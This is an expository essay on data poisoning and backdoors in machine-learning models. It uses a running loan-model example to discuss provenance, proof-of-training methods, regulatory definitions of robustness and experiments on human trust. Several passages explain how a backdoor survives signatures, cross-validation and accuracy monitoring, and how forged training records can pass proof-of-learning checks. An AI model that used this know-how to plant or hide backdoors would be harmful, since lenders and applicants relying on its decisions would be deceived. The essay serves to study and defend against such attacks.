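*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the blog flyingpenguin, agrees with the call for provenance but objects to the argument for it. A malicious retrained copy has a new hash, so a user who accepts only the original release is safe from it. Auditors who have the weights can also run the detection methods that need them. If a model runs only on a provider's servers, the provider can replace the weights at any time, and the customer has no file to check.

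The blog is right about substitution, because every retrained or edited model described above, including those from the low-cost demonstrations, would fail a check against the original maker's signature. Semgrep's worry still applies to a model that was already bad when its maker signed it.

Suppose the 20 invented borrowers who bought musical instruments are already in the file when the lender receives it. The supplier has signed the file, and the lender trains its model on exactly those records and signs the weights. A year later, a branch office downloads the model and finds that the hashes match, both signatures are valid, and the provenance record has no gaps. The model still approves an applicant with poor finances who names musical instruments as the purpose of the loan, because the invented borrowers were in the file before it was signed and the checks detect only later changes.

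### Proving how a model was trained

A provenance record could also be false about the training itself. A company might say it trained a model on the lender's 10,000 loans when it had secretly added 20 of its own. A proof of training would show that particular weights came from running a particular program on particular data.

The most direct way to prove that a model is unchanged is to train it again. Semgrep recalls a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) that secretly added a backdoor to everything it compiled, including new versions of itself. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed the backdoor. As a response, flyingpenguin describes reproducing the software independently with a second compiler and comparing the results. For a model, this means retraining it from data whose origin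 someone has vouched for, which outsiders can do only if they have access to the data.

If a lender uses a logistic regression model that trains in a second, an auditor can retrain it for almost nothing. Retraining a large language model costs as much as the original training, and it may not give identical weights, because GPUs can add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding.

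Checking only parts of the training is cheaper. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results. If the trainer cheated in a share c of the intervals and the verifier checks m of them at random, the chance of catching the cheat is about

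1 − (1 − c)<sup>m</sup>.

With 1,000 intervals, checking ten at random takes about 1% of the compute used in the original training. This check has a 65% chance of exposing a trainer who cheated in 100 intervals, but only a 1% chance if the trainer cheated in one. That is a serious weakness against backdoors, because a few hundred poisoned documents could fit into a single interval. A verifier should always check the last interval, because clean training can weaken an earlier backdoor, which gives a cheat a reason to insert it at the end.

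The comparison also has to allow for rounding differences, so a dishonest trainer's records don't have to match exactly to pass. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) showed that a trainer could produce records that pass the check without training the model honestly.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof of training can give a much stronger guarantee. The trainer first publishes a code that commits it to a dataset without revealing the contents, then proves that the weights came from running the agreed program on that dataset. The lender could use this to satisfy a regulator without handing over its borrowers' records. The proof would reveal whether a company had secretly added 20 loans to the agreed file, but not whether a supplier had included invented borrowers in the file from the start.

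Such proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents a system for an image classifier with ten million parameters. Producing a proof took about 15 minutes per training step of only 16 images, while checking it took 130 milliseconds, however long the training had been. At that rate, a proof for 1,000 steps would take more than ten days to produce. The classifier is also less than a thousandth the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

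## Why robustness is called a pillar of trust

A loan applicant has to rely on the lender's model without being able to retrain it, search its weights or check its signatures. In 2018 IBM described robustness as one of the "pillars" of trust in AI systems, and governments and regulators soon adopted similar language. They did not all mean the same thing by robustness, and they rarely distinguished between predicting that people will distrust a fragile system and judging that they should.

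### IBM's pillars

Aleksandra Mojsilović, then head of AI foundations at IBM Research, named four pillars of trust: fairness, robustness, explainability and lineage (provenance). In this account, a robust system is safe from attack and manipulation. VentureBeat quotes Mojsilović as saying that a fair system that can't resist attack "won't be trusted".

Alongside the pillars, the same team proposed in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) that companies selling AI services publish a standard document about each one, similar to the energy label on a refrigerator. The supplier would answer questions about the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage, including whether anyone had tested its robustness to adversarial attacks. The supplier could add new test results later but couldn't remove old ones.

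Such a document is useful because many buyers lack the expertise to judge AI services themselves. Arnold and colleagues cite the "market for lemons", an economic theory about used cars. Suppose one company's loan model resists tampering and costs $120,000 to supply, while another's is fragile and costs $80,000. A lender that can't tell them apart might offer $100,000 for either. The first company would lose money at that price, so it would stop selling, leaving only the fragile model. If buyers could trust a factsheet, the first company could charge more.

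A bare "yes" to the question about attacks wouldn't help much, because it leaves out the threat model. Suppliers may also choose test conditions that make their product look good, which is why Arnold and colleagues want standard tests. But they also proposed that factsheets be voluntary at first and that suppliers do their own testing, so buyers would depend on the party with the most to gain from a good result.

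The paper treats robustness to changing conditions, such as a recession that alters who repays loans, as part of safety, and robustness to attacks, including poisoning, as part of security. This is a sensible way to divide work between statisticians and security staff, but a lender whose predictions start to go wrong may not know at first which of the two it needs.

In *Trustworthy AI*, an IBM presentation, Varshney (2021) compares trustworthy systems with trustworthy people. One example is the runner Eliud Kipchoge, who won 13 of the 15 marathons the presentation lists. His record shows reliability, and Varshney says the closest equivalents in AI are fairness and robustness to both changed conditions and attacks. The comparison works better for changed conditions, because Kipchoge ran on many courses and in many kinds of weather, but presumably nobody tried to interfere with him. Similarly,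 a loan model's record with past applicants is little evidence of how it will perform once someone looks for its weak points.

IBM has since revised the list, and its *Pillars* now names explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. The description of robustness mentions attackers who poison training data. Lineage is no longer a separate pillar, though transparency includes disclosing what data went into a model. Such disclosure protects less against tampering than lineage does, because a buyer can learn from it that the lender trained on 10,000 past loans, whereas a full provenance record could show that somebody edited the file between delivery and training.

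### What other organisations mean by robustness

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission concluded in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. *Algorithm Impact Assessment* (Koshiyama and Engin, 2019), a guide to assessing automated decisions, closely follows the group's checklist. It describes robust systems as safe, secure and "not vulnerable to tampering", and assesses them on four criteria: resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reliable, reproducible results. Counting accuracy as part of robustness can mislead, because a more accurate model might score better overall even if it is easier to attack.

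Their worked example is credit scoring. It compares groups of applicants by gender and ethnicity, but it marks worst-case analysis "not applicable". Its suggested tool for robustness is cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. Suppose the lender's file contains the 20 invented borrowers who bought musical instruments. In ten rounds of cross-validation, each round would hold back about two of them. The model would learn from the other 18 to approve loans for musical instruments, so it would predict "repaid" for the two it hadn't seen. The test would count both predictions as correct, so the backdoor would slightly improve the model's score.

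The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, separates security from robustness differently in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. *What goes into an explanation?* defines security partly as protecting a system's components from unauthorised modification, and robustness as working reliably and accurately in practice. It puts resistance to adversarial attacks under robustness. By these definitions, it is a security failure if an intruder edits the lender's weights, and a robustness failure if an applicant can change the decision with a small lie on the form.

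The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, said in its 2019 *AI Principles* that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable", and lists data poisoning as a concern under a separate characteristic, "secure and resilient".

| | What robustness covers | Where poisoned training data belongs |
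|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Changed conditions and attacks, under separate headings | Security |
| Koshiyama and Engin | Attacks, fallback plans, accuracy and reproducibility | Robustness |
| ICO | Working in practice, including under adversarial attack | Not named, but closest to security |
| NIST | Performing well in varied circumstances | Security and resilience |
| IBM | Unusual inputs and attacks | Robustness |

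A lender could therefore pass a "robustness" review under some of these schemes without anyone looking for tampering in its loan records.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change what they do by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their technical protections must include ways to prevent, detect and deal with attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pretrained components (model poisoning). The rest of the list, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. An explanatory passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, adds that providers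 should consider the underlying computer infrastructure, which would include shared graphics processors.

In terms of the four-part definition of robustness, the article names several modifiers but leaves the domain and the tolerance open. It doesn't specify how many altered records a loan model must withstand or how much its decisions may change, and it requires only that providers take measures suited to the circumstances and the risks. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits a hacker better than an employee whose job includes editing the loan records, although the list of attacks doesn't limit poisoning to outsiders.

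The Act separates tampering from robustness, much as the FactSheets proposal separated security from safety. *Article 15*, a compliance summary from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions separately from cybersecurity tests. Machine learning researchers usually don't make this distinction. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that their work on robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's output from both hostile and innocent causes. An engineer who calls a loan model robust may therefore mean something different from what the lender's lawyer understands.

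None of this binds the lender yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the systems whose new deadline is 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

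One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, the law presumes that it has met the matching requirement, so the standards will determine much of what Article 15 requires in practice. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. They missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

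Two of the unfinished standards matter most here. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was open for comments until 6 January 2026, according to Serbia's standards body, ISS. The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, repeats Article 15's list of attacks, and its public consultation ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to *prEN 18282* (2026) from the Lithuanian standards body, LSD. The German standards body, DIN, says the cybersecurity draft gives "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure adequately achieves its goal. Such criteria could supply the limits that the law leaves out.

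To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that drafts could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. When a draft skips the vote, any comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version, so the first edition may contain gaps that reviewers already pointed out.

### Two different claims

Mojsilović's "won't be trusted" is a prediction about people, and so is the ICO's view that information about security and robustness helps to reassure them. Only observation, such as experiments on users, can show whether these claims are true. But users can feel reassured by a fragile system or suspicious of a robust one, so their reactions don't show whether a system deserves trust.

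The other claim is that people should not trust a fragile system, whether or not they do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) offer a way to make this precise. In their account, a person trusts a system to keep a particular promise, called a contract, and that trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the promise causes it. One way to check is to imagine that the system lost this ability. If the person would still trust it exactly as before, their trust is unwarranted.

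Suppose one applicant trusts the lender because its website looks professional. No amount of tampering with the model would change that trust, so it is unwarranted even if the model is very robust. Another applicant trusts the lender because an independent auditor tests the model's robustness every year and publishes the failures. A failed test would change this applicant's mind, so their trust depends on how robust the model is.

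The case for demanding robustness can then run as follows:

1. People affected by an automated decision can't check it themselves.
2. Relying on a decision is warranted only if interference would not have changed it.
3. Such interference is feasible.
4. Accuracy tests can miss it.

If all four are true, then relying on an automated decision is warranted only if somebody has assessed the system's robustness.

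### Testing the premises

The first premise is mostly true of applicants, who can correct errors about themselves but can't see other people's records in the file. It is also partly true of the lender, which finds out which approved borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have. If a dishonest employee made the model refuse a competitor's customers, the lender couldn't detect this from unpaid loans.

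But people reasonably rely on many things they can't check. Arnold and colleagues mention car brakes and laser eye surgery, which people trust because of testing, standards and long experience. When people can't check a decision they rely on, someone else has to check it, and the results have to reach them.

The second premise is the most disputable. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, supports a similar principle with an analogy from the theory of knowledge. Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. The person's belief about the time is true, but it would have been false if they had looked a minute sooner, so most of us would hesitate to call it knowledge. Similarly, a model might correctly recognise a stop sign but would have failed if someone had put a small sticker on the sign. Hornischer calls this an analogy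 because a model's output needn't be anything like a belief.

The second premise is plausible only for interference that somebody has a realistic opportunity and motive to attempt. A prankster could climb the town hall and reset a working clock, but as long as nobody has, people who glance at it still know the time. Similarly, someone with full control of the lender's computers can always replace the model, however robust it is. If the mere possibility of interference were enough to destroy warrant, nothing would ever be warranted.

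It also depends on what the lender has promised. If the lender promises only that the model is right about 80% of the time on ordinary applications, a person can be justified in trusting that promise even if the model is easy to attack. Most applicants presumably also expect that nobody has rigged the decision.

Even then, the decision has to withstand interference, and a robust model is just one way to achieve this. A lender might run a fragile model on a locked-down computer, verify signatures on its files, restrict who can edit loan records, and check every application against payslips. If those precautions work, few people could change a decision, even though the model would fail many laboratory tests. The draft cybersecurity standard likewise covers organisational as well as technical measures.

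Experiments strongly support the third premise, because many of the attacks researchers carried out were cheap and quick. Known real-world attacks are much rarer. Carlini and colleagues, Microsoft, and Semgrep each knew of no real case of the kind of attack they had examined.

The lack of known attacks is more reassuring if attacks are likely to be discovered. Suppose there had been 20 successful attacks. If each had a 50% chance of discovery, the probability that all 20 stayed hidden would be about one in a million, so finding none would be strong evidence that there weren't 20. If each had only a 10% chance of discovery, that probability would be 12%, and finding none would be weak evidence. Existing detectors miss many kinds of backdoor, so the true discovery rate is probably closer to 10%.

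Another explanation for the lack of incidents is that attackers have easier options. Someone who wants one undeserved loan can forge a payslip without knowing anything about training data. The lender should therefore not spend its whole security budget on preventing poisoning. But its applicants and investors rely on thousands of decisions at once, and a single successful backdoor could affect many of those decisions.

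The fourth premise holds for backdoors and for tampering aimed at one person, but not for general sabotage. A lender worried only about general sabotage could rely on an accuracy test using loans that the saboteur couldn't alter.

So the original conclusion was too strong. Relying on a loan decision is warranted only if someone competent has good reason to believe that realistic interference would not have changed it. That reason can come from tests of the model, protection of the data, or both. Tests of the finished model are not enough on their own, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test. An assessor also has to ask who trained the model, on what data, and whether anyone monitored the process.

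### Why not every decision can be robust

The argument so far concerns one decision at a time. Requiring all of a model's decisions to be robust leads to an absurd result.

Suppose the lender promises that whenever its model approves someone, it would also approve anyone whose income is within $100 of theirs and whose form is otherwise the same. Suppose also that 701 people apply who differ only in income, from $90,000 down to $20,000 in steps of $100, and the model approves the first. To keep the promise, the model must also approve the second, who earns $89,900. Because it approved the second, it must approve the third, and so on down to the person who earns $20,000.

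Hornischer proves this for models in general. If small steps through realistic inputs can connect any input to any other, then a behaviour can be robust in this sense only if the model shows it always or never. Reducing the margin from $100 to $1 doesn't help, because it only adds more steps between inputs.

Guarding against lies in only one direction doesn't help either. A lender might reasonably claim that one applicant would still be refused after overstating their income by up to 5%. If it made the same claim about every refused applicant, refusing someone at $20,000 would mean also refusing them at $21,000, then at $22,050, and after 48 steps at more than $200,000.

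Hornischer points out that the training data can vary instead of the input, so the same reasoning applies to poisoning. Suppose a training program guarantees that flipping one label never changes a decision, whatever the training data contains. If 10,000 loans are labelled "repaid", someone could flip the labels one at a time until they all say "defaulted". No single flip may change an applicant's decision, so the applicant gets the same answer from both sets of labels, which means the model has learned nothing from them. Voting among separately trained models avoids this problem because its guarantee varies from one applicant to another and disappears when the vote is tied.

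The chain has to run through possible applicants, so it sometimes has a gap. Nobody asks for a loan halfway between a car loan and a kitchen loan, so a lender could approve every car loan and refuse every kitchen loan without breaking its promise about incomes. The result then applies within each group. Sometimes the result is welcome. If "similar" means identical in everything except gender or disability, each chain contains only people with the same finances, and giving them all the same answer is what the law would require and most people would want.

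Hornischer's main theorem needs no distances or chains. It starts from four principles that look reasonable for any behaviour of a model, such as approving an applicant:

1. If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows the behaviour.
2. If a behaviour is trustworthy, then wherever the model shows it, the model shows it robustly, meaning in all similar cases too.
3. If a trustworthy behaviour is absent in some case, there is a case in which it is robustly absent.
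4. If approving is trustworthy, so is being hard to trick into approving.

To see the conflict, call an applicant "exposed" if the model refuses them but approves someone similar. A small lie would get such an applicant approved. Suppose at least one applicant is exposed. By principle 4, leaving applicants unexposed is a trustworthy behaviour, which this model lacks. By principle 3, there must then be an applicant, say Ana, who is exposed along with everyone similar to her. The model therefore refuses everyone similar to Ana. But Ana is exposed only if the model approves someone similar to her, which is a contradiction. So nobody can be exposed, and the model never refuses one applicant while approving a similar one.

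The proof adapts an argument that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963, which shows that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known by someone. In both arguments, a modest-looking claim about what is possible implies something too strong to be plausible.

### Weaker kinds of robustness

A fixed margin for every case is too strict a requirement for most tasks, so Hornischer does not conclude that no model deserves trust. The requirement can work where cases fall into well-separated groups, but loan applicants don't, because some repay while others with nearly identical files default.

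One alternative is to let the margin vary. If the lender approves everyone who earns more than $50,000, an applicant on $60,000 has a margin of $10,000 and an applicant on $50,001 has a margin of $1. Every approval has some margin and the model can still refuse people, but this version gives up principle 3. The only exposed applicant is the one who earns exactly $50,000, so no exposed applicant has only exposed neighbours, as Ana did.

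This condition is too weak. Hornischer shows that a typical neural network that outputs "yes" when its score passes a threshold meets it automatically, however its developer trained it, including when adversarial examples fool the network easily. Even a margin of a fraction of a cent satisfies the definition, though it is too small to protect anyone.

The third version uses probability. The model approves an applicant x robustly if

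P(the model approves x′) > τ,

where x′ is a randomly chosen similar applicant, with closer ones more likely, and τ is a threshold such as 0.7. Suppose the lender's cut-off is still $50,000 and the incomes of similar applicants follow a normal distribution around x with a standard deviation of $2,000. For someone who earns $52,000 the probability is 84%, so the approval is robust. For someone who earns $50,500 it is 60%, so the approval isn't.

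Hornischer considers this the most promising of the three, though unfinished. It too has to give up one of the principles to avoid the absurd result. Randomised smoothing estimates much the same quantity. But a high probability alone protects better against accidents than against attackers, who don't choose their changes at random, so smoothing also needs its proof of a guaranteed distance.

A lender can also weaken the promise in a more practical way, by adding a third outcome. It might approve incomes above $52,000, refuse those below $48,000, and send everyone in between to a loan officer. A lie of less than $4,000 can then never turn a refusal into an approval, although it may get the applicant a review. Approval still isn't strictly robust, since a tiny change could move an applicant with an income of $52,001 into the middle group, but the loan officer can correct that mistake. Although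 the theorem rules out perfect stability for every decision, weaker promises can still be useful.

### Robust but unfair

Robustness keeps a model's behaviour the same, which is good only if the behaviour was already good. Suppose the 100 models in the lender's voting system refuse an applicant by 70 votes to 30, partly because the file leaves out many loans that people from the applicant's town repaid. The lender finds 15 of the missing loans, adds them and retrains. The refusal is guaranteed to stand, because the certificate covers any 20 insertions, whether the records are true or false.

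Koshiyama and Engin list several ways a model can become unfair, and two of them make this problem worse. Old records may preserve the prejudices of the people who made the original decisions, and minority groups often contribute far fewer records than the majority. Methods that limit the influence of a few unusual records then tend to limit the influence of those groups.

This objection has limits, because the lender can make larger changes than an outside attacker can. It can replace thousands of labels, give some records more weight, or choose a different model. Robustness therefore doesn't prevent an owner from correcting an unfair model, but it makes small corrections less effective, and these are often all that an individual borrower can get.

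Mojsilović's remark was about fair systems that can't resist attack, but a similar point applies to robust systems that are unfair. IBM advised developers to strengthen all the pillars together, which is sound advice when the pillars don't conflict. In the example above they do conflict, and the lender has to decide how many true records it is willing to ignore to protect itself from the same number of false ones.

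### Poisoning as protest and protection

Some people poison data because developers are using it without their permission. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement whose members hope to feed future models enough misleading material to make them less useful. There may be no public case of a successful attack on a major model, but people are openly attempting one.

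Others want to protect their own work. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for owners to publish program code that people can still use but that model developers gain little by training on. An earlier method worked only if the owner altered the whole dataset, and it usually broke the code. The new method alters 10% of the dataset, and all of the code still compiles and runs correctly. Owners can give a clean copy to anyone they allow to train on it. In the paper's threat model, the developer who takes the code is the attacker, and the owner poisons the dataset as a defence.

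The two practices harm different people. Protective poisoning mainly affects developers who fine-tune on code they had no permission to use, and is meant to keep them from benefiting from it. A protest that spreads falsehoods across the web could harm anyone who later relies on the model for advice, including people who share the protesters' grievance. TechRadar warns of collateral damage for this reason.

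The argument about warranted trust still holds for both practices, because relying on answers corrupted by poisoned data is a mistake whatever the poisoner's motive. But both practices complicate the idea that robustness benefits everyone. When a developer learns to filter out protective poison, its customers get a more reliable model, but the owners of the code lose a way to refuse its use in training.

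Developers can avoid much of this conflict without any technical defence by asking for permission and paying for clean copies. But permission wouldn't have helped the lender, because its data supplier willingly handed over the 20 invented borrowers.

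## Whether people's trust responds to robustness

The prediction that a system open to attack "won't be trusted" is true only if people can tell robust systems from fragile ones and treat them differently. Hardly any experiments have tested this directly. The closest evidence suggests that people respond to the errors they see and to who vouches for a system, and neither is a good guide to robustness.

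### Trust and reliance

Suppose the lender's model now advises a loan officer, who makes the final decision. Researchers can measure her stated trust with a questionnaire and her reliance by counting how often she follows the model's advice. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that some researchers focus on how often people agree with a system when it is wrong.

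Agreement alone can mislead, because the officer might have made the same decision without the model. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice, and then check whether the person switches. For numerical estimates, a common measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If the officer first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, the model estimates 80%, and she settles on 75%, the weight is 0.75.

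Lee and See (2004) argued that trust should match what an automated system can do, and that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, in which people follow a system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), which builds on their work, describes how people who overestimate a system become less vigilant, while those who underestimate it may ignore good advice.

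Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and two officers each follow it 80 times.

| | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100 |
| Officer B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |

Both officers have a reliance rate of 80%, but officer B would have done better by following the model every time. A questionnaire might not distinguish them either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of asking for an overall trust rating without connecting it to evidence of how well the system performs.

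### The shortage of direct experiments

An ideal experiment would give people two models that are equally accurate on ordinary cases, one robust and one fragile, and tell some of the people about the difference. No published study appears to have done this or measured how people react to a robustness score or certificate.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors, four of them about trust. A program made the first selection from titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some, but even if the true number were many times higher, it would still be a tiny share of the field.

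The closest experiment is in Lu, Li and colleagues' *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with advice from a model that was normally 96% accurate. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the model named the wrong species. For some participants, these five were photographs that people generally found easy, and for others they were chosen at random. The researchers then measured how much participants relied on the model's advice for ten more photographs, all unaltered.

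Participants who had seen the model fail on easy photographs relied on it less afterwards, but the effect was small. The choice of photographs explained about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model. The difference in stated trust was even smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). There was no significant difference in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it.

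Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment can't show how much trust an attack destroys compared with no attack. But its results fit poorly with the prediction, because participants' reliance depended on where the model's mistakes occurred, even though they all used the same, equally fragile model. The model was right about all of the last ten photographs, so anyone who had stopped relying on it by then was ignoring correct advice.

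Fan and colleagues also simulated attacks on a person working with a model over ten tasks. More attacks didn't always do more damage, because the simulated person noticed the errors and stopped relying on the model. This result follows largely from the rules the researchers gave the simulated person, but it illustrates how visible errors can limit an attack and why an attacker would prefer errors that nobody notices.

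Experts might notice tampering in the input itself. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered mammograms by adding or removing signs of cancer. The altered versions led a diagnostic model to the wrong answer in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Five breast-imaging specialists then labelled a mixture of real and altered images as real, not real or unsure. Each specialist identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images.

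The specialists also doubted real images. In a set of 100 real images, two of the five specialists recognised about 90% as real, but the other three recognised far fewer. A training session with pairs of real and altered images made two of the five worse at recognising real ones. These specialists had been asked to judge whether images were real, which radiologists aren't asked to do in their ordinary work. The loan officer has even less evidence to judge by, since a false income of $54,000 looks exactly like a true one.

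### Learning from visible errors

Without direct experiments, the best evidence comes from studies of accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments in which people learned a model's stated accuracy and then saw how well it did in practice. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, whether measured by questionnaire or by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. The effect of the stated accuracy could also change with the accuracy people observed. If robustness scores work in the same way, a published score might influence people's trust at first, but experience with the model could strengthen or weaken that effect.

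People can also overreact to mistakes. Lu and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), among others, as showing that people often lose trust in a model after seeing it fail, even if it performs well overall.

Explanations seem to affect people's trust in a model less than its results do. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that telling people how the model's predictions had turned out increased the weight they gave its advice more reliably than anything else tested, while making the model easier to interpret had no robust effect. Yet about 52% of the studies in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) tried to improve trust by making systems more transparent.

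If people judge by visible errors, they may prefer the less robust model. Someone who watched Levine and Feizi's defense, a vote among 50 models, classify 100 CIFAR-10 photographs would see about 30 mistakes, compared with about five from an undefended network. Nobody seems to have tested this with users, but they probably wouldn't trust the vote more unless they were told why it made more mistakes.

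### A good score that hides a defect

A backdoored model resembles a product that passes the usual tests but has a hidden fault. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, created a small market for such products. They gave 330 people 30 decisions each, ten of them about approving loans. For every decision, participants could use their own judgment or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Some participants saw each system's test accuracy, but a third of the bad systems also had high scores. The fault in these systems was the quality of their data, which only one group of participants could see.

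How much a high score should reassure someone depends on how common bad systems are. If λ is the share of bad systems, and good and bad ones receive high scores with probabilities γ and β, then

P(good | high score) = (1 − λ)γ ÷ [ (1 − λ)γ + λβ ].

In the hardest version of the market, nine out of ten systems were bad. With γ = 1 and β = 1/3, a system with a high score had a 25% chance of being good. Someone who picked at random among the high scorers would be right about 34% of the time, well below the roughly 55% the researchers expected people to achieve alone.

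Participants used the scores sensibly when choosing a system and avoided many of the bad ones, but seeing the scores had no significant effect on how often they delegated. In the hardest market, participants who couldn't see data quality still delegated 988 of 3,000 decisions, even though this lowered their earnings on average. Participants learned whether each decision was right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad didn't improve significantly. The group that could see everything delegated too little. They could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions.

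Erlei and colleagues say that their measure of quality leaves out robustness, and suggest adding it in future studies. Their bad systems were also far easier to catch than a backdoored one would be, because they gave wrong answers most of the time.

### Why a backdoor escapes notice

General sabotage does leave evidence for users. Suppose a saboteur lowers the accuracy of the lender's model from 80% to 70%, and the officer learns the outcomes of 100 decisions. If the model was right on 70 of them, that result is about 17 times as likely from the sabotaged model as from the original, so the officer has good reason to be suspicious.

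A backdoor breaks this feedback, because the model makes no extra errors until the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger appears in a share q of ordinary applications, and the officer would recognise the backdoor at once if she saw it work. After n decisions without incident, her odds that the model has a backdoor should be

odds after = odds before × (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

If the trigger appears in one application in 100,000, then 1,000 good decisions should lower the odds that the model has a backdoor by only 1%. If only the attacker ever uses the trigger, the odds shouldn't fall at all until the attacker applies. But the officer has watched the model perform well 1,000 times, and the experiments on accuracy suggest she will rely on it more. Her growing trust is reasonable as a judgment of ordinary accuracy, but it would have grown in the same way if the model had no backdoor, so it isn't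 warranted trust in the model's resistance to tampering.

The formula is also too generous, because the officer probably wouldn't recognise the backdoor when it worked. For example, someone with poor finances might ask for a loan to buy musical instruments, get a recommendation for approval from the model, and default a year later. If a fifth of borrowers default anyway, the lender learns almost nothing from one more default, and the person who knows what happened has no reason to report it.

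### What people say they want

Surveys reach far more people than experiments, but they measure only stated trust. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% used them regularly and 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. About 70% thought regulation was needed. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* adds that about half of respondents didn't feel they understood AI, or when and how it is used.

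A lack of stated trust doesn't stop people from relying on AI, so a fragile system could keep its users after losing the public's trust. People may use AI because it saves time or because their employer expects it, and many loan applicants can't choose whether a lender uses a model.

MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,000 US adults, who were 32.5% more likely to trust a medical AI that performed at least as well as a medical professional. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by other organisations also increased trust. Data security influenced trust too, but a hospital can keep its patients' records secure and still use a model that somebody else poisoned. These answers concern hypothetical systems, and they suggest that people want someone qualified to have checked the AI more than they want to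 check it themselves.

### What a label adds

Certification labels are meant to meet that wish. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI from 0 to 100, first without a label and then with one. Each person rated one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, chosen from medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval. With the label, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones, which are small to medium effects. The same people gave both ratings and had just read about the label, so some may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers expected.

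By contrast, *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, though trust increased among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they also understood these seals least. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses a theory that could reconcile the two studies: labels may help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy, and do little for systems that people strongly trust or distrust. The larger gain for high-stakes uses, which started near the middle of the scale, fits this theory, but several other explanations could also account for it.

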